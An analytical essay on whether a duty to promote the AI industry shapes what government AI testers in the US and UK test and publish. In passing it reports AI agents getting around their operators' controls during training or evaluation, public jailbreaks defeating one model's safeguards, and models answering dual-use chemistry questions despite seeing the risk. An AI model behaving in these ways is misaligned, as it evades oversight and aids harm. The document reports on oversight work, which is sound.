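# Whether a promotion mandate matters for AI testing bodies without enforcement power

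## Testing bodies that can inform but not forbid

A government AI testing body evaluates AI models and reports what it finds. The United States and the United Kingdom each founded one in November 2023. Both focus on frontier models, the most capable ones, and look mainly for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Neither can keep a model off the market. A developer can refuse a test, or accept it and release the model even if the result is bad.

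The American office also has duties on behalf of the industry whose models it tests, including a duty to oppose foreign regulation of that industry. People who follow the subject disagree about whether this matters when the office has no enforcement power, which is legal authority to compel access to a model, order changes to it, fine its developer or block its release. Voluntary access is access that the developer grants by agreement and may refuse or withdraw. A promotion mandate is an official duty to advance an industry's growth, competitiveness or adoption. A body with a promotion mandate has a dual mandate if it must also find or police the same industry's risks.

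### From a test to a finding

Most of the work is measurement. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, a November 2024 post by the UK AI Safety Institute, describes three methods. In automated benchmarks, testers ask a model hundreds of questions to get a quick measure of what it can do. In red-teaming, experts on a threat work through a scenario with the model in depth. In uplift studies, which resemble randomized trials, novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and the testers measure whether the help makes a difference. By the time of the post, the institute had evaluated 16 models.

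One example of such testing is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the American office and announced in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions are deliberately ambiguous. Some ask how to synthesize a protein, for example, when the same procedure could produce something useful or something dangerous. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They were right about half the time, the best about 67% of the time, and in most cases they answered even after recognizing that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, did not find the pattern researchers would expect, which is that models refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low. These results are useful, but a developer whose model answers too freely has no duty to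 change it, and the American office cannot make the developer do so.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyzes the data and shares it with the public, and then prescribes national safety standards. The AI testers can write advice but cannot prescribe standards. In October 2026, the American office and two security agencies issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. All ten are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

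A presidential order of June 2026 expanded federal testing but did not make it mandatory. Officials ask participating developers to hand over certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for which models count and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside can catch an error. The civilian testing office has some role, but its extent is hard to judge from outside because the White House finalized the testing framework in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

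### One American office, three names

The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created it under the president's executive order on AI and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its first aims were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of interested parties on responsible development.

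In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Investing News Network called the change a sharp departure. But Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie quotes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He also urged lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority.

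The two readings are based on different parts of the same document. Lutnick kept the security evaluations, which is Carson's point. He also gave the center the job of defending American companies against foreign rules, and Investing News Network's list of the center's original aims includes nothing similar.

The third name followed an order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the order directs the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name on October 12. The new term covers no new technology, because the order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already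 calls artificial intelligence, in a passage reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

### The mission, line by line

The NIST web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current mission as a general role and six duties. The table sorts these by whether they have CAISSI examine AI systems, advance the American industry's interests, or do some of each. "SI" is the official abbreviation for super intelligence.

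| What CAISSI is to do | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| Serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing" commercial SI | Both |
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of SI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Both |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Testing |
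| Evaluate the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition | Both |
| Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors | Testing |
| Coordinate with defense, energy, homeland security, science and intelligence officials on evaluation methods and on evaluations | Testing |
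| Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure "U.S. dominance" of international SI standards | Promotion |

Some of these classifications are debatable. NIST helps many industries write voluntary standards, and a standard can constrain a company as well as help it sell. Tracking international competition requires much the same tests as tracking risk, and it is listed under "both" because officials can use the results to judge who is ahead as well as who is dangerous. Counting every service to industry as promotion would make CAISI look more promotional, while counting only advocacy would leave just the last row as promotion.

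On either count, CAISSI has had a dual mandate since June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce gave it nearly the same list under its old name, CAISI. The current list replaces "AI" with "SI" and the name of a particular NIST laboratory with "NIST staff". Any effect the promotional duty has on testing therefore did not begin with the new name.

The only purely promotional duty in CAISI's mission concerns other countries, and the mission does not include raising AI sales or adoption in the United States. That aim belongs to NIST, the institute that CAISI's staff work for, which has broader promotional aims than the center. Craig Burkhardt, while acting director of NIST, said the goal was to "remove barriers to American AI innovation" and speed the use of American AI around the world. A consortium that NIST announced in 2026 is to focus on "AI innovation and adoption".

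Still, a duty abroad can conflict with testing at home. Suppose CAISSI finds that an American model gives novices real help in making a pathogen. A foreign regulator could cite the finding as grounds for a new rule, and CAISSI's own officials might then have to argue that the rule is burdensome and unnecessary. A finding against a Chinese model creates no such conflict, because it serves both the testing duty and the competitive one. CAISI evaluated two Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It needed nobody's permission because both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their files. It does need permission for most leading American models, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that widened its access that year.

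CAISSI's mission does not require it to publish. The center is to "lead" evaluations and assessments, but the mission does not specify who gets to read them. The center therefore did not breach its mission when it stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August 2026.

### A British institute with a narrower mission

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a useful comparison because its mission does not include promotion. In 2024, its staff wrote that their purpose was to "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems." Their list of subjects was somewhat longer than the examples in CAISI's mission and included autonomous behavior and effects on society.

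The UK AI Safety Institute wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that its staff never endorse a model as safe. The staff also cannot release all their results, which often contain sensitive material. The government at the time planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which the staff called a critical step toward the power and independence they needed. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

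UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also has the job of growing the British AI sector. The department signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum covers investment in British AI infrastructure as well as cooperation with the institute, so the department is hoping for investment from a company whose models its institute tests. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) pointed out that the government has reason not to antagonize the heads of these firms, because they can expand or withdraw an industry it is counting on for growth.

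In both Britain and the United States, the officials above the testers have a promotion mandate, but only in the United States do the testers have one too. Comparing the two countries may therefore help show whether a promotion mandate inside the testing body makes a difference of its own, but the bodies also differ in other ways. CAISSI, the American body, runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and ABC News reports that the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to an office there. Either fact could change what CAISSI tests and publishes, even if its mission text had no effect.

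The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to a general-purpose model, fine its developer and restrict the model's sale under the EU's AI Act.

### Two positions on testers without power

People have long worried about dual mandates at regulators that have enforcement power. When a regulator must also help its industry grow, each strict decision works against that goal. Companies immediately see and complain about delays and lost sales, but no one records the accident that a strict rule prevented. Officials can make this tradeoff internally, so outsiders don't see what they gave up. This is partly why, in 1974, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and licensed nuclear power.

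An AI tester has no license to grant too easily, and people draw opposite conclusions from that.

Those who worry about the promotion mandate think it is more dangerous in a body without enforcement power. Such a body has only the content and wording of its reports to influence developers who might fix a flaw, agencies deciding whether to buy, and legislators deciding whether to write a law. Softness in a report is also hard to detect. When a regulator goes easy on a company, a court or legislature can examine the decision on file, but a lenient tester leaves only a slightly milder report, or none. Staff who know their center also exists to defend American AI could choose the gentler comparison for the headline, or delay a report that would be awkward that month, without lying or being ordered to. Some critics of CAISSI already fear that its findings could be softened in deference to the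 industry, according to ABC News. However, they were talking about its new ties to the White House, which is a concern more about political control than about the mandate.

The argument on the other side is about access. A testing body without enforcement power can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it, and developers have more reason to give access to a partner than to an adversary. TIME reports that British officials concluded early on, after a strained negotiation with the AI companies, that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them, because the institute could not do its job without their models. Joint work can also bring in skills that a small office lacks. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that his company contributed the capacity to build good tests and the government contributed expertise across different risks. The government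 chose chemistry as the subject, and Fenkell thinks it has to be the one to analyze the results and make policy. On this account, testing depends on CAISI being industry's point of contact, and the old objection to dual mandates is much weaker because CAISI cannot issue orders and so has none to withhold.

People on this side can add that removing the promotional duty would change little. The tester would still need the developers' goodwill, as any body with voluntary access does, whatever its mission. It would still answer to politicians and have to keep dangerous details secret. UK AISI has no promotional line in its mission and still withholds results. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which one camp can cite as a sign that partnership works and the other as a sign that the companies find the center comfortable.

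The dispute is therefore about how much the mandate adds to pressures that would exist without it. The two sides should expect different things in at least one kind of case, an American open-weight model. CAISI can download such a model without asking anyone, so it depends less on the developer for access, particularly if the developer withholds no other models. The duty to defend American technology abroad applies equally to these models. If CAISI treated them more gently than comparable Chinese ones, the mandate, along with political pressure, would explain this better than the need for access.

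## Why developers let a government tester in

The argument for partnership starts from the fact that a tester without enforcement power needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. Developers will consent only if they trust the tester with the product and expect something in return. A tester that went looking for embarrassing findings would lose that trust, and a company has little to gain from working with an adversary. Developers would then turn the tester away, and the government would learn what a model can do only when everyone else did. Someone who accepts this argument will want the tester to be the industry's partner, and may see an official duty to help the industry as a good way to reassure developers.

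### Who makes the argument

The Biden administration tried a limited form of compulsion. Under the president's 2023 executive order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times what went into most models then on sale, had to tell the Commerce Department that the model existed and what red-teaming the company was doing. Officials would have received reports, not the model itself. Another Commerce office was still working out the details when Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, discussed the rule in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025).

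Kelly's institute relied on companies' consent, which she did not describe as hard to get. She thought companies were "eager to work with us" because an accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation and because her staff could bring in experts from across the government. She also stressed that the institute was not a regulator, but she linked this to the need to stay nimble in a new field. Her case was about what companies would gain and did not depend on a warning that they would turn away a tougher tester. British officials came closer to that warning when they chose to keep the companies' goodwill rather than pressure them.

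Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025, thought the companies needed even less persuading. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he said the 2023 commitments, in which companies first promised access, had not been difficult to negotiate, because taking part was in the companies' own interest. He admitted that he had no direct view of those talks. If he is right, companies are less likely to withdraw their consent than the partnership argument assumes, and a tester could be somewhat less agreeable without losing access.

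By 2026 some companies were defending the tester themselves. In June, while officials were putting the president's new testing order into effect, OpenAI and others spoke to the administration about CAISI's importance and about preserving its power, according to unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trade groups joined in. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) appears among the endorsers in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*. The bill would establish a testing center at NIST and strengthen its voluntary work with companies, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The interest was not new. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed a letter to Congress about the institute from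 ITI and ARI (2024), alongside safety groups such as Encode Justice. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group.)

It is hard to know why the companies defended CAISI. A company might value the center's scientists, or it might expect the alternative to be worse. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that the June order could complicate companies' release plans if national security officials judged a model risky and delayed it. Neither reason requires CAISI to have a promotion mandate, although a company that feared strict officials might welcome one.

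### What the agreements contain

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies were to jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

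CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which the center later took down on White House instructions, said that developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so testers need them out of the way to find out what the model can do. The announcement also said that evaluators from other agencies can take part and that some of the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models not yet released.

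The table compares what NIST announced on each occasion.

| Term | August 2024 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the tester gets the model | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Condition of the model | Not announced | Often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Who takes part | The US institute, with UK AISI helping on feedback | CAISI and evaluators from across government |
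| What the developer gets back | Suggested safety improvements | Information to support voluntary improvements |
| Time allowed for testing | Not announced | Not announced |
| What the developer may withhold | Not announced | Not announced |
| Confidentiality | Not announced | Not announced |
| Developer's review before publication | Not announced | Not announced |

The last four rows matter most to anyone worried that findings will be softened. Checking a draft for errors and trade secrets is an ordinary protection for a developer, but a veto would let it decide what the public learns. NIST's announcements don't show which of these rights the companies have, if either. NIST also did not explain who decides whether a new model is "major" enough to hand over.

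Reich recalled "detailed agreements" covering how the institute got access and when it could share information about its tests. Kelly said in 2024 that the government keeps company information confidential, but she was talking about the mandatory reports under the Biden order, so her remark doesn't establish the terms for voluntary tests.

The agreements allowed the institute to publish unfavorable results. In November 2024 it released its evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings, the testers used jailbreaks that were already public (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to get answers the model should have refused to give. The institute published a report on OpenAI's o1 in December.

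There is one sign that the promotion mandate affected the agreements themselves. CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements, and NIST said this was to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The duty to oppose foreign regulation came from those directives, but they also include the security testing, and NIST did not announce which clauses had changed. Comparing the old and new versions would be about the most direct way to find out whether the new mission made the terms easier on developers.

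### What developers get out of it

Both Kelly and Microsoft pointed to the government's expertise. Kelly said her institute could draw on defense and intelligence staff for expertise on cyberattacks, and on the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services for expertise on biological risks. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in May 2026 that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security knowledge complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Even a developer that hires virologists can't easily find out what the government knows about a hostile state's weapons program.

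Testing also gives developers free security work. OpenAI and Anthropic both described concrete improvements to their systems that came out of research by CAISI and UK AISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Providing this service gives the testers no reason to test leniently, because they help a company most by finding its worst flaws, and a conflict arises only when they have to decide whether to tell anyone else about them.

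Credibility is another reason to let a tester in. Reich said that outside testing lets companies claim "we are not grading our own homework" and may protect them from some liability if an AI system causes a disaster. He worried about this benefit because people could mistake a few narrow tests for a government stamp of safety. Developers may therefore benefit partly because the public reads too much into the tests.

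Companies may also hope for relief from state law. When OpenAI signed in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", in a statement reproduced in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interprets this as an indirect criticism of SB 1047, though Altman did not name the bill. SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that OpenAI had criticized and that, unlike a voluntary agreement, carried penalties. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive makes the link more explicitly. It would authorize CAISI, give it $300 million over three years and override state AI laws. This shows that some legislators see a federal tester and weaker state laws as a package, but not that any developer granted access in exchange.

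A developer may also sign to avoid harsher government action. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* suggests that the companies signed because they had watched the administration punish Anthropic and did not want to be next. That is a commentator's inference. Companies also don't usually negotiate this kind of deal in a day, though they may have known what the White House was considering before newspapers reported it. If Engadget is even partly right, some companies signed under pressure, and the partnership argument overstates the role of goodwill.

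### A small model of access

Simple arithmetic shows where the partnership argument is right and what it depends on. The setup and numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose 100 developers each have one model with a problem. A tester that gets in finds and publishes the problem with probability *q*. Publication would do the developer damage *d*, which is spread evenly across developers from 0 (trivial) to 1 (severe). Taking part is worth *b* to each developer. A developer agrees to the test if the damage it expects is no greater than the benefit, that is, if *q* × *d* ≤ *b*.

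| Chance of publication (*q*) | Benefit (*b*) | Models tested | Adverse findings published | Average damage per published finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 50 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.50 |

At *q* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.3, even the developer with the most to lose agrees. If the tester doubles its chance of publishing to 0.6, every developer with *d* above 0.5 refuses. The tester then sees half as many models but publishes twice as large a share of what it finds, so the number of published findings stays at 30. In general, once some developers refuse, the share that agrees is *b*/*q*. The share of all models that ends in a published finding is therefore *q* × *b*/*q* = *b*, which doesn't rise when the tester becomes more willing to publish.

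Publishing at the higher rate also makes the average published finding only half as damaging as before, because the developers with the most damaging problems drop out. This is a real argument for publishing less, and the best one. But a tester can keep publishing at the higher rate if it can offer developers more. Raising the benefit to 0.6 brings every developer back and doubles the number of findings.

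The result depends on developers knowing in advance how bad their problem is. If they don't know, each expects the average damage of 0.5. At *q* = 0.6 the expected loss is then 0.3, which a benefit of 0.3 just offsets, so every developer agrees to testing and the tester publishes 60 findings. Real developers have partial knowledge, because they test their own models first but want outside experts partly to find problems they might have missed.

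Pressure works the same way as a benefit. If refusing would leave a developer 0.3 worse off, perhaps because it fears a mandatory review, then a benefit of 0.3 has the same effect as a benefit of 0.6 without that pressure.

A promotion mandate can affect access only by changing one of the quantities in this calculation, and which one it changes matters a great deal. If officials help a developer with foreign governments, *b* goes up, and the tester can publish more without losing any developers. If staff hold back awkward results, *q* goes down. If they publish everything but word it gently, *d* goes down. Halving every developer's damage at *q* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3 restores full access and yields 60 findings, each of which does half as much damage. That seems worthwhile unless the developer would have fixed the problem only because of the greater damage.

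### Whether the tester also has to be a promoter

People who defend CAISI's mission by pointing to access tend to conflate having no power to regulate an industry with having a duty to promote it. The Atomic Energy Commission had both the power and the duty. The US AI Safety Institute of 2024 had no power to regulate and no duty to argue against foreign rules. Its successor, CAISI, has had the duty since June 2025 but still lacks the power. Under the partnership argument, developers have good reason to prefer a tester that can't punish them and can keep their secrets, but that alone doesn't show that they need an advocate. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation is based on the same idea of a body that can't punish and keeps secrets.

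The order of events counts against that further step. Anthropic and OpenAI signed ten months before the commerce secretary gave the center its promotional duty. When Reich left, just before the new administration took office, no company had quit the voluntary arrangement, as far as he knew. The comparison is imperfect because the old institute also presented itself as good for business. NIST described the institute's task as helping to "accelerate safe AI innovation", and Kelly told a CSIS interviewer that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation. But a critical report can serve that purpose by getting a flaw fixed and giving customers a reason to trust the next version. It's harder to see how a critical report about an American model serves the center's duty to resist foreign regulation.

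Britain's experience also shows that developers will admit a tester with no promotional duty, and even advertise what it finds. According to SC Media, UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute, which was still awaiting its own first test of an Anthropic model. Two years later, UK AISI was, if anything, further ahead. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because UK AISI is better funded and has more than three times CAISI's staff, so it may simply find more, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately.

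The most serious threat to UK AISI's access in 2026 came from the Trump administration, which had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their models before release. The administration reversed that request by October, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A more industry-friendly mission at UK AISI would not obviously have helped, because the threat did not come from the companies.

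NIST's testing of facial recognition software shows that developers may keep volunteering for tests even when the results are widely publicised. Brookings reports that since 2017 developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms to NIST, which has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers use the rankings to compare products, so a high rank is worth money. That reward is mostly missing for frontier models, because doing well on a test of whether a model helps with nerve agents doesn't win customers. NIST also has promotional aims of its own, so the example can't show what a tester without any would achieve. It does show that a developer will risk public embarrassment if the possible benefit is large enough, which is the effect of a high *b* in the arithmetic above.

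Anthropic's case comes closest to testing how much unfriendliness a developer will tolerate. The American institute published the jailbreaks against its model in 2024, and Anthropic kept cooperating. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was fighting the government in two lawsuits when its renegotiated agreement with CAISI became public, according to Tom's Hardware. The company evidently did not need the whole government on its side. But the published jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the report probably did it little damage. A company with so many enemies in Washington may also have wanted to keep one good relationship there.

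The best evidence that the promotion mandate matters is that access grew after CAISI received it. CAISI had announced agreements with two developers at that point and with five less than a year later. This is roughly what one would expect if Google, Microsoft and xAI had held back from a safety institute but felt comfortable with a center that calls itself industry's point of contact. One would also expect it if they were worried about mandatory review, or if the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed everyone that spring. Microsoft cited CAISI's expertise as its reason, and Google declined to comment. Some in the industry do value the promotional side. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, includes a statement from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, which supported a bill to authorize CAISI partly because it would help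 promote "trusted U.S. AI tech abroad". The document quotes no AI developer, however, and a developer that wants promotion might still accept tests without it.

A promotional duty could even make testing less attractive to developers. If they want to show that they aren't the only ones judging their models, they need a tester whom outsiders trust. A finding that a model is safe is less useful to its developer if the public knows that the tester must also defend American models abroad.

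The duty might also reassure developers about the future. A developer may trust the testers today and still fear that they will become regulators, or will hand their findings to people who want to be. An official mission to oppose burdensome rules makes that seem less likely. But the reassurance is weak, because the duty is about foreign rules and a commerce secretary could remove it from the mission as well as add it. Clear written terms on who may see a result, and when, would address the same fear more directly.

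## Which tests are run and which results are published

Once a testing body has access to models, officials still decide which ones to test, what to test them for, and whether anyone outside the government learns the results. A promotion mandate could affect each of these decisions even if no one alters a finished report. For example, officials could publish selectively, releasing flattering results and withholding awkward ones.

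### The published record

The American office published seven stand-alone assessments of AI models between November 2024 and July 2026. Each came out after the model's release, so customers had no government report at launch. Staff had tested the two American models before release and shared the findings with the developers.

| Published | Model | Country | Timing | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
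| Nov 19, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | US | Tests before release, report 28 days after | Public jailbreaks got around the safeguards in most cases |
| Dec 18, 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | US | Tests before release, report 13 days after | Largely on par with comparable models, but better at cryptography challenges |
| Sep 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | China | After release | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
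| Dec 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China | 36 days after release | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| May 1, 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | China | After release | About eight months behind the frontier |
| Jul 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China | 31 days after release | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
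| Jul 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China | 7 days after release, before the open weights were due | Well below the best American models at cyberattacks, but willing to attempt them |

Before the center got its promotional duty in June 2025, it had reported on two American models and no Chinese ones. Since then it has reported on seven Chinese models, in five reports, and no American ones. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy, also counts five reports on Chinese models. If the two reports on American models and the five on Chinese models had come out in random order, the American ones would come first only one time in 21, so chance is a poor explanation for the switch.

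The table leaves out a pilot from late 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three general benchmarks. NIST said the purpose was to learn how to run a joint test. The institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but used them anyway. Counting the pilot would add a third American model to the period before June 2025.

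Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments, but two reports on Chinese models followed. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on July 8, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the report came out nine days later. CAISI still publishes about methods. In November 2026 it asked for comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance can help every tester, but it doesn't show a buyer or a legislator how any particular model performed.

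### What the tests measure

The 2024 reports focused on the dangers models posed. The American and British institutes tested Claude's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development for NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and then tried to break its safeguards. A month later, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covered the same three abilities but not safeguards. Readers therefore couldn't compare the two companies on safeguards, where Claude had done worst. The old American institute had no promotional duty when this gap appeared.

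By September 2025 the subjects of the center's evaluations had changed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers cyber tests and jailbreaks, but also what the models cost to run, how often people download them, and how often they repeat misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party. The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes download counts too. In June 2025 the commerce secretary had given the center a duty to assess foreign adoption and the state of international competition, along with its promotional duty. Price and popularity are relevant to that assessment, though they are not safety risks. Their inclusion is the clearest effect of the new mission on the center's testing.

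The competition duty seems to have influenced which tests CAISI runs more than which results it publishes, since CAISI has published results unfavorable to American industry. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also published its view that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, which meant that no American company had a better one.

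Testers can also tilt a result by choosing benchmarks. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The gap between models varies by subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by only 100% to 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but by 78% to 44% at rewriting programs in a different programming language. A tester who wanted the Chinese model to look further behind could give mathematics less weight, while DeepSeek had an incentive to give it more.

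CAISI sensibly committed to its benchmark suite in advance, so that staff couldn't pick benchmarks by their results, and gave equal weight to each of five subject areas. But outsiders have to take the commitment on trust, and it doesn't cover the decision to publish. CAISI also revises the suite. The GLM-5.2 report, two months later, adds a test of writing software exploits and drops one of abstract reasoning. Such revisions are normal, because old tests become too easy for newer models, but each is another choice that readers can't easily check.

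The choice of which risks to test is even harder to check. CAISSI's mission directs its security tests toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." These risks are serious, and a small office has to choose what to test first. But an office that wanted to avoid awkward findings would do best to avoid testing the subjects likely to produce them, because there would then be no results to suppress or leak.

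The government designs some of its tests with outside partners. It worked on the DualChem chemistry questions with Scale AI, which builds testing systems for companies as well as governments. According to FedScoop, experts wrote the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are fair.

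This arrangement could bias a test if Scale wanted to please AI developers, or to please officials who might commission more tests. Its head of policy said the company could build similar tests in any area the government cares about. DualChem itself shows little sign of bias. Officials picked a dangerous subject, and the main results were embarrassing for the industry as a whole, although FedScoop's account doesn't name any model that did badly. The partnership dates from February 2025, before the center had a promotional duty, so the duty can't explain why a company helps write the tests.

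### Why the reports on American models stopped

The timing counts against blaming the promotion mandate. The last report on an American model came out in December 2024, and the center published no assessment of any model between then and June 2025, when it got its promotional duty. The writer in Just Security recalls that the institute tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but that the results sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. Publication had therefore stalled before the mission changed, even for a Chinese model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an office that had published only two assessments could easily go five months without another.

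A simpler explanation is that the administration asked for reports on Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and party propaganda and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this passage in a letter to the commerce secretary. Neither the plan's instruction nor the mission's search for security vulnerabilities has an equivalent for American models.

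But CAISI stopped doing what the plan asked. Its first two reports on Chinese models included censorship results. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, the model went along with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The three reports from 2026 have no such results, and Khanna asked the secretary whether the center would test for censorship in future. Promotion can't easily explain the change. Evidence that Chinese models repeat propaganda gives customers a reason to buy American ones, so an office devoted to selling American AI would have kept publishing it. Either someone had another motive for dropping the subject, or the staff thought their time was better spent on other work.

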